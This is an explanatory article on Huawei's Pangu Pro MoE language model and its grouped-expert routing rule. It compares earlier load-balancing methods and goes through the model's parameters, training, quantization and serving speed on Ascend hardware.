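# Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the Mixture of Grouped Experts architecture

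## Uneven expert load and its remedies before May 2025

Pangu Pro MoE is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Huawei described in May 2025 and released on 30 June 2025. It has 72 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) and uses about 16 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A model of this size runs on several processors at once. In models of this type, some processors usually receive more work than others, and the rest stand idle until the busiest one finishes. In *Pangu Pro MoE*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) set out to remove that delay with Mixture of Grouped Experts (MoGE), a routing rule under which every token uses the same number of sub-networks on each processor. Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and another Huawei project had already worked on uneven load.

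### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward part with many sub-networks, called routed experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Designers can therefore add parameters without adding much arithmetic per token. Many models, including Pangu Pro MoE, also have shared experts, which run for every token, so their load does not depend on routing.

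The choice of experts falls to the router, a small matrix $\mathbf{W}$ with one column per routed expert. A token reaches the layer as a vector $\mathbf{h}$. The router multiplies the two and gets one score for each of the $N$ experts. It keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns the surviving scores into positive weights that add up to one. The selected experts process $\mathbf{h}$, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the weights:

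$$\mathbf{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\mathbf{h})_i\,E_i(\mathbf{h}),\qquad G(\mathbf{h})=\mathrm{Softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h},K)\big)$$

Suppose four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K=2$. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two get exactly zero, so the hardware can skip them. Some models, including the one in Google's *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts. This changes the weights but not the selection, because a softmax preserves the ranking.

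The Top-K routing formula handles each token separately and does not account for where an expert is stored or how many other tokens have already selected it.

### Why the busiest device sets the pace

The experts in a large MoE model hold most of its parameters, too many to fit on one device. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, therefore copied the attention layers to every device but stored different experts on different devices, an arrangement called expert parallelism. Each MoE layer then exchanges data between devices twice, first to send tokens to their experts and then to return the results. The next layer cannot begin until all the results have arrived.

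*Pangu Pro MoE* gives an example in which 24 experts are divided evenly among four devices and a token uses eight of them. An even spread would use two experts on each device, but Top-K routing might select four on the second device and none on the first. If every expert takes equally long, the layer then takes twice as long as it would with an even spread, because it has to wait for the second device.

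Processing many tokens together reduces this imbalance only partly. If 1,000 tokens each use eight experts, they require 8,000 expert computations, or 2,000 on each of four devices when the load is even. If one device receives 3,000 instead, the layer takes 50 percent longer, and the other three devices are idle for an average of 44 percent of that time. This happens in every MoE layer, often with a different device carrying the most load, so the delays add up.

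Uneven load also affects learning. An expert that no token selects receives no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust parameters, so it stays poor and tokens continue to pass it over. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the other experts' parameters contribute almost nothing. To prevent collapse, it is enough for every expert to get a fair amount of training over the long run. But to keep devices from waiting, the load must be even across devices in every step, regardless of how each device's share is divided among its experts.

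### Penalties and capacity limits, 2020 and 2021

Lepikhin and colleagues trained a translation model of 600 billion parameters with two experts per token, and used both a soft and a hard remedy. The soft one was an auxiliary balancing loss, a penalty that joins the ordinary training objective and rises when some experts receive more tokens than others. They wanted to minimise the mean square of each expert's share of tokens. That share comes from counting, however, and a count has no gradient. So they replaced one of the two factors in the square with the router's average weight for the expert, which does have one. Fedus and colleagues gave the penalty the form that later work mostly follows:

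$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\alpha\,N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives expert $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With four experts and a perfectly even load, the sum times $N$ equals 1. If one expert gets 70 percent of both the tokens and the probability, and the others get 10 percent each, it equals 2.08. Because $f_i$ acts as a fixed multiplier, training pushes the router's probability down hardest for the experts that are currently busiest. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

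The hard remedy was to cap the tokens each expert accepts at an even share of the batch times a "capacity factor", such as 1.25. Tokens beyond the cap were dropped, meaning they skipped the experts in that layer and went on to the next layer unchanged. Google's hardware needs fixed sizes, so experts with room to spare also computed on empty slots. The cap therefore guaranteed equal work per expert, though some of that work was wasted. Fedus and colleagues reported that they typically dropped fewer than 1 percent of tokens.

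The penalty alone guarantees much less, because it influences average load during training, and no training loss corrects an uneven batch once the model is in use. Its strength is also hard to set. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.01 and found routing collapse at the low end and a notably worse model at the high end. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still lists the penalty as a standard remedy, but also warns that it can conflict with the main task.

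### Alibaba's expert prototyping, 2021

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *M6-T*, doubted that load balance affected model quality. At Alibaba, they trained a model on images and text for 500,000 steps, once with the auxiliary loss and once without. The loss evened out the load, but the model trained with it had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 9.97 on image captions, against 9.72 for the one without. The result suggests that moderate imbalance mainly affects speed, though a test on one small model with one expert per token doesn't settle the question for the far larger language models that followed.

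Their proposal bears directly on Huawei's later rule. Their software found the top $K$ experts by searching for the maximum $K$ times in a row, which became slow as $K$ rose. So they split the experts into $k$ groups, or "prototypes", and gave each group its own router. The routers worked in parallel, each picking the best expert in its group, and the layer summed the chosen experts' outputs. In a model of over 10 billion parameters, a training step took 467 milliseconds with two groups and 493 with ordinary top-2 routing.

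Restricting the choice of experts made little difference to perplexity when the experts had ample capacity. With four experts per token, the grouped version reached a caption perplexity of 8.39, compared with 8.28 for free selection. With two, the grouped version was slightly better, at 8.73 against 8.77. Under a tight capacity limit, it was clearly worse, at 9.41 against 8.52 with four experts per token, though Yang and colleagues found that larger models were less affected.

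Expert prototyping is very close to MoGE. Pangu Pro MoE takes the best expert from each of eight groups, and M6-T's rule with eight prototypes would produce the same pattern of selection. M6-T's general form also allows more than one expert per group, as MoGE's does. The routers differ, since MoGE scores all experts with a single router before it selects within groups, while each prototype has its own router. The larger difference is in purpose, because Alibaba's engineers wanted speed and quality and regarded imbalance as a minor matter. If they had put each prototype on its own device, every device would have received the same number of tokens. Huawei's contribution is therefore the link between groups and devices, more than the idea of choosing within groups. *Pangu Pro MoE* describes its routing strategy as "novel", and its reference list omits M6-T.

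### DeepSeek's device limit and router bias, 2024

By 2024 designers had moved to smaller and more numerous experts. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 160 routed experts and used six per token, so one token might need experts on six different devices. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) explains that DeepSeek limited each token to experts on a small number of devices. This limits the communication between devices for each token, but it can exclude the device that holds the best expert for that token.

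The limit does not balance load by itself, because every token could still use the same few devices. In the case with 24 experts, a limit of two devices would place all eight of a token's experts on half of the hardware, and the load would even out only if different tokens in the batch used different devices. (MoGE, by contrast, sends each token to every device.) DeepSeek therefore also kept auxiliary losses, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes at three levels: expert load, device load, and traffic between devices. A penalty on device load addresses the cause of waiting more directly than a penalty on single experts, but it does not guarantee balance in any particular batch.

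Wang and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, then found a way to steer the load without a penalty. They gave each expert an offset, or bias, $b_i$, which the router adds to the expert's score when it selects the top $K$. The bias does not enter the weights with which the layer combines the outputs. It starts at zero, and after each training batch it moves by a small fixed step $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{c}-c_i)$$

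Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar{c}$ is the average over all experts. An expert that received more tokens than average becomes slightly harder to select in the next batch, and one that received fewer becomes slightly easier to select. Since the update uses token counts instead of gradients, it does not pull the model's other parameters away from the language task.

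The rule relies on the previous batch to avoid a flaw in an earlier method, Expert Choice (2022), which made the load perfectly even by letting each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. Under Expert Choice, whether an expert picks a token depends on later tokens, which a model does not yet have when it writes one token at a time. In training, the selection also leaks information about the tokens the model should learn to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, the leak could amount to 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

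"Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts" compared the bias rule with an auxiliary loss ($\alpha$ = 0.001) on two models. In the model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the busiest expert received on average 72 percent more tokens than an even share under the auxiliary loss and 4 percent more under the bias rule. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the excess fell from 52 to 4 percent and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92.

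Those load figures cover a whole validation set, but devices wait for one another in every step. Wang and colleagues found that the balance within a step approaches the overall balance only as the number of tokens in the step grows. This helps training, which uses huge batches. A system that answers a few users at a time handles far fewer tokens per step, so expert load under the bias rule varies much more by chance. Users may also ask about topics that were not in the training data, which changes how often each expert is chosen.

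DeepSeek-V3, a model of 671 billion parameters, combines the bias with a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It also sends each token to at most four nodes (servers that each hold several processors). When the model is in use, according to Li, DeepSeek stores extra copies of the busiest experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the bias and the weak loss but removes the limit on nodes.

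### Moving the experts: Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025

Huawei took a different approach earlier in May 2025 with a much larger model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend NPUs, which are processors for neural networks. Each layer has 256 routed experts and uses eight per token.

The team first tried the older remedies on a test model of 20 billion parameters. A capacity limit with a factor of 1.5 dropped about 6 percent of tokens, and about 8 percent in the full-size model, well above the rate that Google had reported. It also raised the training loss by about 0.008 with 64 experts and 0.017 with 256, so the team stopped dropping tokens. A strong auxiliary loss, at $\alpha$ = 0.01, kept the load nearly even but again made the model worse at its main task. The team settled on a penalty that counts tokens across a group of devices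 sharing a set of experts, so that a single text can use experts unevenly.

That left some imbalance between devices, so the team moved experts between them. A planner averages each expert's recent load over a sliding window and uses the result as a forecast. A greedy algorithm then looks for an arrangement of experts that would give each device about the same total load. Before the next pass through the model, the devices swap the experts concerned, along with the training algorithm's data for each one. To save traffic, they do this only in layers where the imbalance has grown.

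This scheme does not change which experts the router chooses for each token. The team reported that it reduced device imbalance by 80 to 90 percent in models with many small experts. Model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the processors' peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful training work, rose by a relative 10 percent. Some imbalance is inherent in the approach because the forecast is accurate only when coming batches resemble recent ones, and no arrangement of experts across devices can balance the load when a single expert receives more than one device's fair share.

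## The grouped routing rule and the model described in May 2025

With Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei let the router choose experts freely and moved the experts to even out the load. MoGE instead keeps the experts in place and requires the router to select the same number from every device for each token, so the system doesn't need to predict which experts will be busy.

### How the router chooses

Before training, the engineers divide the $N$ routed experts into $M$ groups of equal size. Each device normally stores one group. The number of experts per token, $K$, must be a multiple of $M$ so that each group can supply $K'=K/M$ experts.

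When a token arrives, the router scores all the experts and applies one softmax to the full set of scores:

$$\mathbf{S}=\mathrm{Softmax}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

It then cuts $\mathbf{S}$ into one piece per group, keeps the $K'$ highest scores in each piece and replaces the others with zero. The resulting weights, $G'(\mathbf{h})$, take the place of $G(\mathbf{h})$ in the layer's weighted sum of expert outputs:

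$$G'(\mathbf{h})=\big(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{S}_1,K'),\ldots,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{S}_M,K')\big)$$

Because the softmax comes before the selection, these weights add up to less than one, and the formulas in *Pangu Pro MoE* do not scale them back up. The model has 64 routed experts per layer, in eight groups of eight. It selects the highest-scoring expert from each group, so $K'=1$, and also runs four shared experts for every token.

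Suppose, in a smaller case, that eight experts sit on four devices, two on each, and that a token uses four of them.

| | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Top-4 routing | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.10 | none | none | 0.80 |
| MoGE | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

Top-4 routing assigns 2, 2, 0 and 0 experts to the four devices. MoGE assigns one to each, so the layer finishes this token in half the time. But MoGE skips the second-best expert and uses the seventh-best, and the selected experts hold 0.57 of the total score instead of 0.80. The devices also do equal amounts of arithmetic even though their experts influence the result unequally. The expert on the first device has a weight of 0.30, and the one on the fourth has a weight of 0.04.

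The example probably overstates the loss, because it applies both rules to the same scores. The groups are arbitrary when training begins, so a model trained with MoGE from the start can develop experts that are useful together in different groups, where the router can select both.

The rule still removes most combinations of experts. Choosing one expert from each of eight groups of eight allows $8^8$ = 16,777,216 selections, while a free choice of eight from 64 allows 4,426,165,368, about 264 times as many. Larger groups would restrict the router less. For example, taking four experts from each of two groups of 32 would allow 1,293,121,600 selections but guarantee balance on only two devices. With eight groups, the same model can run evenly on two, four or eight devices, because each device can store the same number of whole groups.

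### The imbalance score

To measure uneven load, Huawei's team defined an imbalance score for a batch $X$ of $|X|$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{IS}(X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\Big[\max_i T_i(X)-\min_i T_i(X)\Big]$$

Here $T_i(X)$ is the number of expert computations that device $i$ performs for the batch. In the example with four devices, the score for the single token is 2 under Top-4 routing and 0 under MoGE. With one group per device, MoGE gives every device exactly $K'|X|$ computations, so the score is zero for any batch.

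For Top-K routing, the team simulated 64 experts on eight devices, with eight experts per token and a batch of 16 tokens. The probability of an imbalance score above zero was nearly 1. This is weak evidence of a serious imbalance, because the score is zero only when each device receives exactly 16 of the 128 computations. The size of the imbalance matters more. Under the simulation's assumptions, the busiest device would receive about 22 computations on average instead of 16, and the layer would take over a third longer than with an even load. With 1,600 tokens, the excess would shrink to between 3 and 4 percent, because chance differences largely cancel out in a large batch.

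The simulation assumed that tokens are assigned to experts at random, which is not how a trained router works. If most users ask about programming, the experts that handle code will be busy with all of those tokens, and a larger batch will not even out the load. Balancing methods used in training limit how strongly the router favors particular experts. The simulation therefore shows only the imbalance that comes from chance. The team did not simulate how uneven the load would be for a trained Top-K model in service.

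### Balance inside the groups

MoGE doesn't prevent the router from choosing the same expert in a group every time. The devices would still have equal loads, but the other seven experts in that group would get no training. The team therefore kept an auxiliary balancing loss of the kind Google introduced, and computed it over the whole batch. They tried taking the router's weights for this loss from the softmax over all 64 experts and from each group separately. *Pangu Pro MoE* reports that the softmax over all experts gave better results, but gives no figures for the difference.

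The team then checked how evenly the trained model used its experts. An even split within a group of eight would give each expert 12.5 percent of the tokens. The team plotted four groups at a shallow, a middle and a deep layer, and the shares were close to 12.5 percent, with slightly larger deviations in the deeper layers. The team credited the MoGE architecture, but the balancing loss is the more likely cause because the routing rule fixes only the total for each group.

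The model used its experts less evenly when the text came from a single field. The team compared two sets of exam questions, C-Eval in Chinese and MMLU in English, with the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming tasks of HumanEval. In the first layer, the model used its experts almost uniformly on all four datasets. By the middle layer, it favoured certain experts for each dataset, and in the last layer these preferences were stronger. Expert use was more skewed for mathematics and programming than for the exam questions.

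Such preferences are the best argument for MoGE. A batch of only programming questions leaves some experts in each group busy and others idle, but every device still does the same number of computations. A penalty or a router bias cannot guarantee this.

The team also measured how often two experts processed the same token. Experts in the same group never did, since the rule allows only one of them. The rate was low for experts in different groups, but the rule ensures this however the router behaves. Two groups of eight form 64 pairs, and each token uses exactly one of them, so the average rate is always 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. The low average is therefore not evidence that the experts had learned different things, although the team took the low rate as a sign that they had.

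### Device timing during training

The team's direct evidence on waiting time comes from training. MoGE reduced the largest difference in running time between devices by more than 50 percent, both in sorting tokens by expert and in the first matrix multiplication inside the experts. *Pangu Pro MoE* gives no absolute times.

If every device performs the same number of expert computations, the difference should fall almost to zero. The team does not explain why some difference remains, but the same number of computations can take different amounts of time. During training, the experts were split across two devices, each holding four groups, or 32 experts. A device's running time depends partly on how its tokens are divided among those experts. Suppose a processor handles tokens in blocks of 16. Two experts with 16 tokens each need two blocks in total, but if one has 17 and the other 15, they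 need three. Memory traffic and variation between chips can also add to the difference. The team also reported the largest gap rather than the average, and a few slow steps can make the largest gap much bigger than is typical.

The imbalance score of zero is therefore exact for the number of computations but only approximate for time. Training is also a mild test of the rule, because it uses very large batches and, in this case, only two devices per set of experts, so chance imbalance would be small even without the rule.

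### The comparison with DeepSeek-V2

The team also compared the model with DeepSeek-V2, using a small sample of web text from the C4 data set and the first MoE layer of each model. The busiest expert in DeepSeek-V2 processed up to 30 percent of the tokens, while each expert in Pangu Pro MoE processed about 12.5 percent, which the team called the ideal.

The 12.5 percent ideal applies only to Pangu Pro MoE, which uses eight of 64 routed experts. DeepSeek-V2 uses six of 160, so an even share would be 3.75 percent, and the busiest expert carried eight times that. The plot may instead show DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller version that uses six of 64 routed experts, according to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025). If so, the even share would be 9.4 percent, and the busiest expert carried 3.2 times that. Using 12.5 percent as the baseline lowers the ratio to 2.4, which makes DeepSeek's experts look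 more balanced than they were and weakens Huawei's own case.

Even with the right baseline, the comparison is weak evidence about MoGE. The two models had different training data and balancing losses, and Pangu Pro MoE uses its experts most evenly in the first layer. Loads per expert also don't show how long devices wait, since a device with one very busy expert may also hold several idle ones. Comparing device loads would have tested the claim directly.

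### The effect on quality

*Pangu Pro MoE* does not compare MoGE with Top-K routing in models of the same size and training. This is the most important gap in the evidence for the design, because the obvious objection to MoGE is that it sometimes rules out the best experts for a token. The benchmark scores show that a model with MoGE can perform well, but not whether it would have performed better with a free choice of experts.

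Yang and colleagues' tests on small models at Alibaba gave mixed results. More recently, *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on models of 4 billion parameters trained on 65 billion tokens. In one model, the router picked the best eight of all 256 routed experts. In another, it picked the best expert from each of eight groups of 32. Grouping slightly raised the validation loss (the average prediction error on text held back from training) from 1.9066 to 1.9179, equivalent to a rise of about 1 percent in perplexity.

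The difference matters at this scale. Both models used improved connections between layers, which had lowered the loss by 0.0194 compared with ordinary connections. Grouping the experts cancelled more than half of that gain. Li and colleagues attributed the harm to cases where several experts relevant to a token fall into the same group, so the token can use only one of them.

Their result may not carry over exactly to Huawei's model. Each group in their test had its own router, so the weights of the selected experts may differ from those under MoGE's single softmax. Their models were also far smaller and had no shared experts, which in Pangu Pro MoE can supply some of what the router leaves out. Still, this is the closest available test of the same selection pattern, and it suggests that grouping reduces quality somewhat. A small loss may be acceptable if even loads make the model much faster,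 since designers could use the saved time for a larger model or more training.

### Where the 72 billion parameters are

The team's configuration table lists 71.99 billion total and 16.50 billion active parameters, and both figures match a calculation from the table's other entries. The model has 48 layers and represents each token as a vector of 5,120 numbers. Each expert has an inner width of 1,344, so with the usual three matrices it has 3 × 5,120 × 1,344 = 20,643,840 parameters. Each layer has 68 experts, including four shared ones, and runs 12 of them for each token.

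Each attention layer has 40 query heads, which look up information in earlier tokens, and eight key-value heads, which supply it. Each head is 128 numbers wide. The query and output matrices have 5,120 × 5,120 entries each, and the key and value matrices have 5,120 × 1,024 each, for a total of 62,914,560 entries per layer. The vocabulary has 153,376 tokens, and the model uses one table to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn vectors into token scores.

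| Part of the model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 63.42 | 7.93 |
| Shared experts | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Attention | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Routers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vocabulary tables | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Sum | 71.99 | 16.50 |

MoGE determines the placement of the routed experts, which hold 88 percent of the model's parameters but less than half of the active ones. The other active parameters belong to parts that run for every token under any routing rule. The active count is slightly high because it includes the whole input embedding table, of which a token reads only one row. Without that table, the count would be 15.7 billion.

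### Training

The team trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend NPUs. This took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. If every chip ran at the peak rate the team gives, 256 trillion operations per second, training would take 15 days, but real training runs take several times longer.

The first phase used 9.6 trillion tokens of general text, including material from many industries, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The second used 3 trillion tokens with a much larger share of science, mathematics and code, and added synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. The team also lengthened the sequences to about 32,000 tokens to fit long chains of reasoning. The last 0.4 trillion tokens came from the highest-quality and most difficult material, and about 20 percent of them were formatted as instructions to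 prepare the model for fine-tuning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ at the start to 10⁻⁷ at the end.

To select the data, the team fine-tuned several earlier Pangu models to evaluate samples from different fields. These models scored every sample for cleanliness, fluency, educational value and richness, and the team sorted the samples into 188 categories to control the mixture. The team tested mixtures for the last phase on a 7-billion-parameter model before using them on the full model.

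The team also reported a 35 percent relative increase in model FLOPs utilisation over an earlier set-up. They attributed it to dividing the model differently among devices, speeding up communication, overlapping communication better with computation, and fusing operations. They did not list MoGE as a cause, so the figure is not evidence of a benefit from the routing rule.

For fine-tuning, the team used three reasoning examples for every example of another kind and went through six rounds of training. They then merged checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved along the way, instead of simply keeping the last one. If $\Theta_{e,i}$ is checkpoint $i$ from round $e$, $n_e$ the number of checkpoints in that round and $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ the model before fine-tuning, the merged model is:

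$$\Theta_{\text{merged}}=\Theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_e \lambda_e\,\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(\Theta_{e,i}-\Theta_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The formula averages the changes within each round and then adds these averages with weights $\lambda_e$. If the weights sum to one, the result is a weighted average of the checkpoints. The team reasoned that checkpoints from different stages have different strengths, which the merged model can combine.

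The last step was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. These groups are unrelated to the groups of experts. Each answer gets a reward, and its advantage is the difference between that reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the rewards came from checking the solution or running the program. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a separate model judged the answers.

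When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. The team found that the rest of the training objective could then push the model towards imitation and away from exploring new answers. They therefore masked these samples to exclude them from the update. They also chose prompts according to how often the current model solved them, so fewer samples needed masking.

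## The speed claims on Ascend 800I A2 and 300I Duo

MoGE should help most when a model is serving users, where batches are smaller than in training. Huawei designed Pangu Pro MoE for the Ascend 800I A2 and 300I Duo and measured its speed on both.

### The two products

The Atlas 800I A2 is a server that combines Kunpeng 920 central processors with Ascend 910 AI processors, according to Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide 08* (2025). The team does not say which version of the AI processor it used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that three models of the Ascend 910B have 64 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,600 GB per second, while a fourth has half as much of both.

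The Atlas 300I Duo is a plug-in card with two smaller chips. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12* (2025) lists its memory, bandwidth, power and peak arithmetic rate.

| Per card | 800I A2 | 300I Duo |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 64 GB (32 GB in one version) | 48 or 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,600 GB/s (800 GB/s in one version) | 408 GB/s for both chips together |
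| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 512 trillion | 280 trillion |
| Maximum power | 310 or 400 W | 150 W |

The 512 trillion operations and 310 W are the team's figures for the chip in its training server, the 800T A2. A third-party specification sheet, EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, lists 400 W for the 910B. Both products now belong to an older generation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) describes a newer inference card with up to 112 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

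### Why decoding depends on memory traffic

A language model responds to a prompt in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it loads from memory for thousands of tokens. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to load the weights again at every step.

At the peak rates in the table, an 800I A2 chip can perform 320 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. A one-byte weight needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore spends more time loading than calculating unless about 160 tokens share each weight, so servers decode many requests together.

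With large batches, an MoE model still does less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size, but it no longer loads fewer weights. For a single request, Pangu Pro MoE loads only the eight routed experts it needs in each layer, and its 16 billion active parameters take up about 16 GB at one byte each. With 456 requests in the batch, practically every expert is used, so the chips load all 72 GB of weights, and each routed expert processes only 57 tokens on average.

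Each request also needs its own key-value cache, which holds what the attention layers computed for earlier tokens. Pangu Pro MoE stores 98,304 numbers per token, or about 0.4 GB for a request of 2,048 tokens at 16 bits per number. The caches for 456 requests take up 184 GB, which together with 72 GB of weights would fill four 64 GB cards. The team ran this test on four cards, so each card almost certainly had 64 GB.

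### How a simulator chose the model's shape

The team chose the model's dimensions to suit this hardware. They first narrowed the range of sizes using the memory bandwidth and latency limits of a single server. Engineers then shortlisted designs from experience, and a simulator estimated how fast each would run. The simulator modelled individual operations using a chip's arithmetic rate, memory and connections, and searched for the best way to divide each design among chips.

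The candidate models had 60 to 80 billion total parameters, 40 to 64 layers, a width of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers per token, and 32 to 64 routed experts. A wider model sends more data in each exchange between chips, while a deeper one makes more exchanges, each with a fixed delay. For example, a model with 48 layers and a width of 5,120 sends about as much data in total as one with 40 layers and a width of 6,144, but it needs 20 percent more exchanges. The best choice depends on how the fixed delay compares with the time needed to move the data.

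In the simulation, the selected design was the fastest on both products, with limits of 100 milliseconds per output token on the 300I Duo and 50 on the 800I A2. The team later tested the 800I A2 at nearly 100 milliseconds, so the headline speed for that product was measured at nearly twice the simulated limit. *Pangu Pro MoE* plots the simulated speeds only relative to a randomly selected candidate and does not compare them with measured speeds. The simulator estimated only speed, so its results are not evidence that this design learns better than the others.

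### Dividing the model among eight chips

The serving design for the 300I Duo uses four cards, or eight chips, and divides each part of the model differently. For attention, the chips form two sets of four, because each CPU controls four chips and traffic between CPUs is slow. Each set handles half of the requests and splits the attention matrices across its four chips.

For the routed experts, the chips form four pairs. Each pair stores 16 experts, or two of the model's eight groups, and each chip holds half of each of those experts' matrices. MoGE activates one expert per group for each token, so every pair runs exactly two expert computations per token. The four shared experts are split evenly across all eight chips. Their combined inner width is 5,376, so each chip gets 672 columns, the same number as in its half of a routed expert.

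The team did not put one group on each chip, which is surprising given the purpose of MoGE. They explained that storing whole experts on separate chips keeps the matrices efficient to compute but "causes load imbalance", the problem MoGE is supposed to remove. They settled on pairs after measuring performance.

One possible reason is that MoGE equalises how many computations each chip performs but not how many experts it loads. Suppose two requests choose the same expert in one group and different experts in another. Both groups perform two computations, but the second loads twice as many weights. In decode, where loading takes much of the time, the chip holding the second group would finish later. Putting two groups on each pair of chips averages out some of this difference. The difference disappears for a single request and for very large batches, in which every chip loads all its experts.

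The team also reduced communication between chips. After attention, each chip has only a partial sum of the result. Originally, the four chips combined these sums so that each had a full copy, which each then normalised separately. In the revised plan, each chip adds up and normalises a quarter of the result before the chips exchange their pieces. The team reported that this halved the data sent and cut the normalisation work by 75 percent.

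The exchanges before and after the experts took about 8 percent of the total time. To hide some of this delay, the team divided the work into small pieces, so a chip can send one piece while it calculates the next. This overlap can save at most that 8 percent.

### Eight-bit numbers and the router

The speed tests used W8A8, a format that stores weights and activations (the values that pass through the network) as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the weights need but leaves only 256 levels. If the largest activation is 100, neighbouring levels are about 0.8 apart, so a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. A few unusually large activations can therefore make all the others less precise.

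A common remedy is to divide each channel (one position in the token's vector) by a factor $s_j$ and multiply the matching weights by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the activations become easier to store. In an MoE layer, the experts and the router all receive the same vector, so they need a common factor. The team took the largest that any of them required:

$$s_j=\max\left(\max_i\frac{\max|x_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W^{i}_j|^{1-\alpha}},\;\frac{\max|x_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W^{\text{gate}}_j|^{1-\alpha}}\right)$$

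Here $x_j$ is the activation in channel $j$, $W^i_j$ and $W^{\text{gate}}_j$ are the weights that multiply it in expert $i$ and in the router, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the factor depends on the activations. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the largest activation is 64, and the largest weights are 0.25 in one expert, 1 in another and 0.16 in the router. The ratios are then 16, 8 and 20. The factor is the largest ratio, 20, and dividing by it reduces the largest activation to 3.2. The layer before the experts already rescales every channel, so it can include this division without extra computation.

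A tiny rounding error can reverse the order of two experts with nearly equal router scores and send the token to a different expert, so the team tuned the 8-bit model to keep both the router's raw scores and its probabilities close to the originals. They also added sample text for rarely used experts, which would otherwise have had too little data to set their 8-bit number ranges.

Huawei then measured how many points the model lost on tests of mathematics, programming, open-ended requests and science. W4A8 stores the weights in only 4 bits.

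| Test | Points lost with W8A8 | Points lost with W4A8 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.37 | 3.68 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.51 | 2.53 |

The W8A8 losses are small. On MATH-500, 0.80 points is four questions out of 500. The W4A8 loss of more than three points on programming is substantial, though the team called the W4A8 losses acceptable. The team did not test the model without the router protection, so the protection's contribution is unknown.

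### MulAttention and SwiftGMM

The team wrote two kernels, low-level programs for particular operations on a chip. One of them, MulAttention, handles attention during decode. As requests became longer and more numerous, attention came to take 30 to 50 percent of total time, and moving cached keys and values took about 70 percent of the attention time. The kernel moves this data in larger blocks and fetches the next block while the chip works on the current one. It also separates matrix operations from other calculations so neither has to wait for the other.

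The team reported that attention became 4.5 times as fast. If attention had previously taken 30 to 50 percent of the total time, this would cut the total time by 23 to 39 percent. The team did not describe the older kernel they used for comparison.

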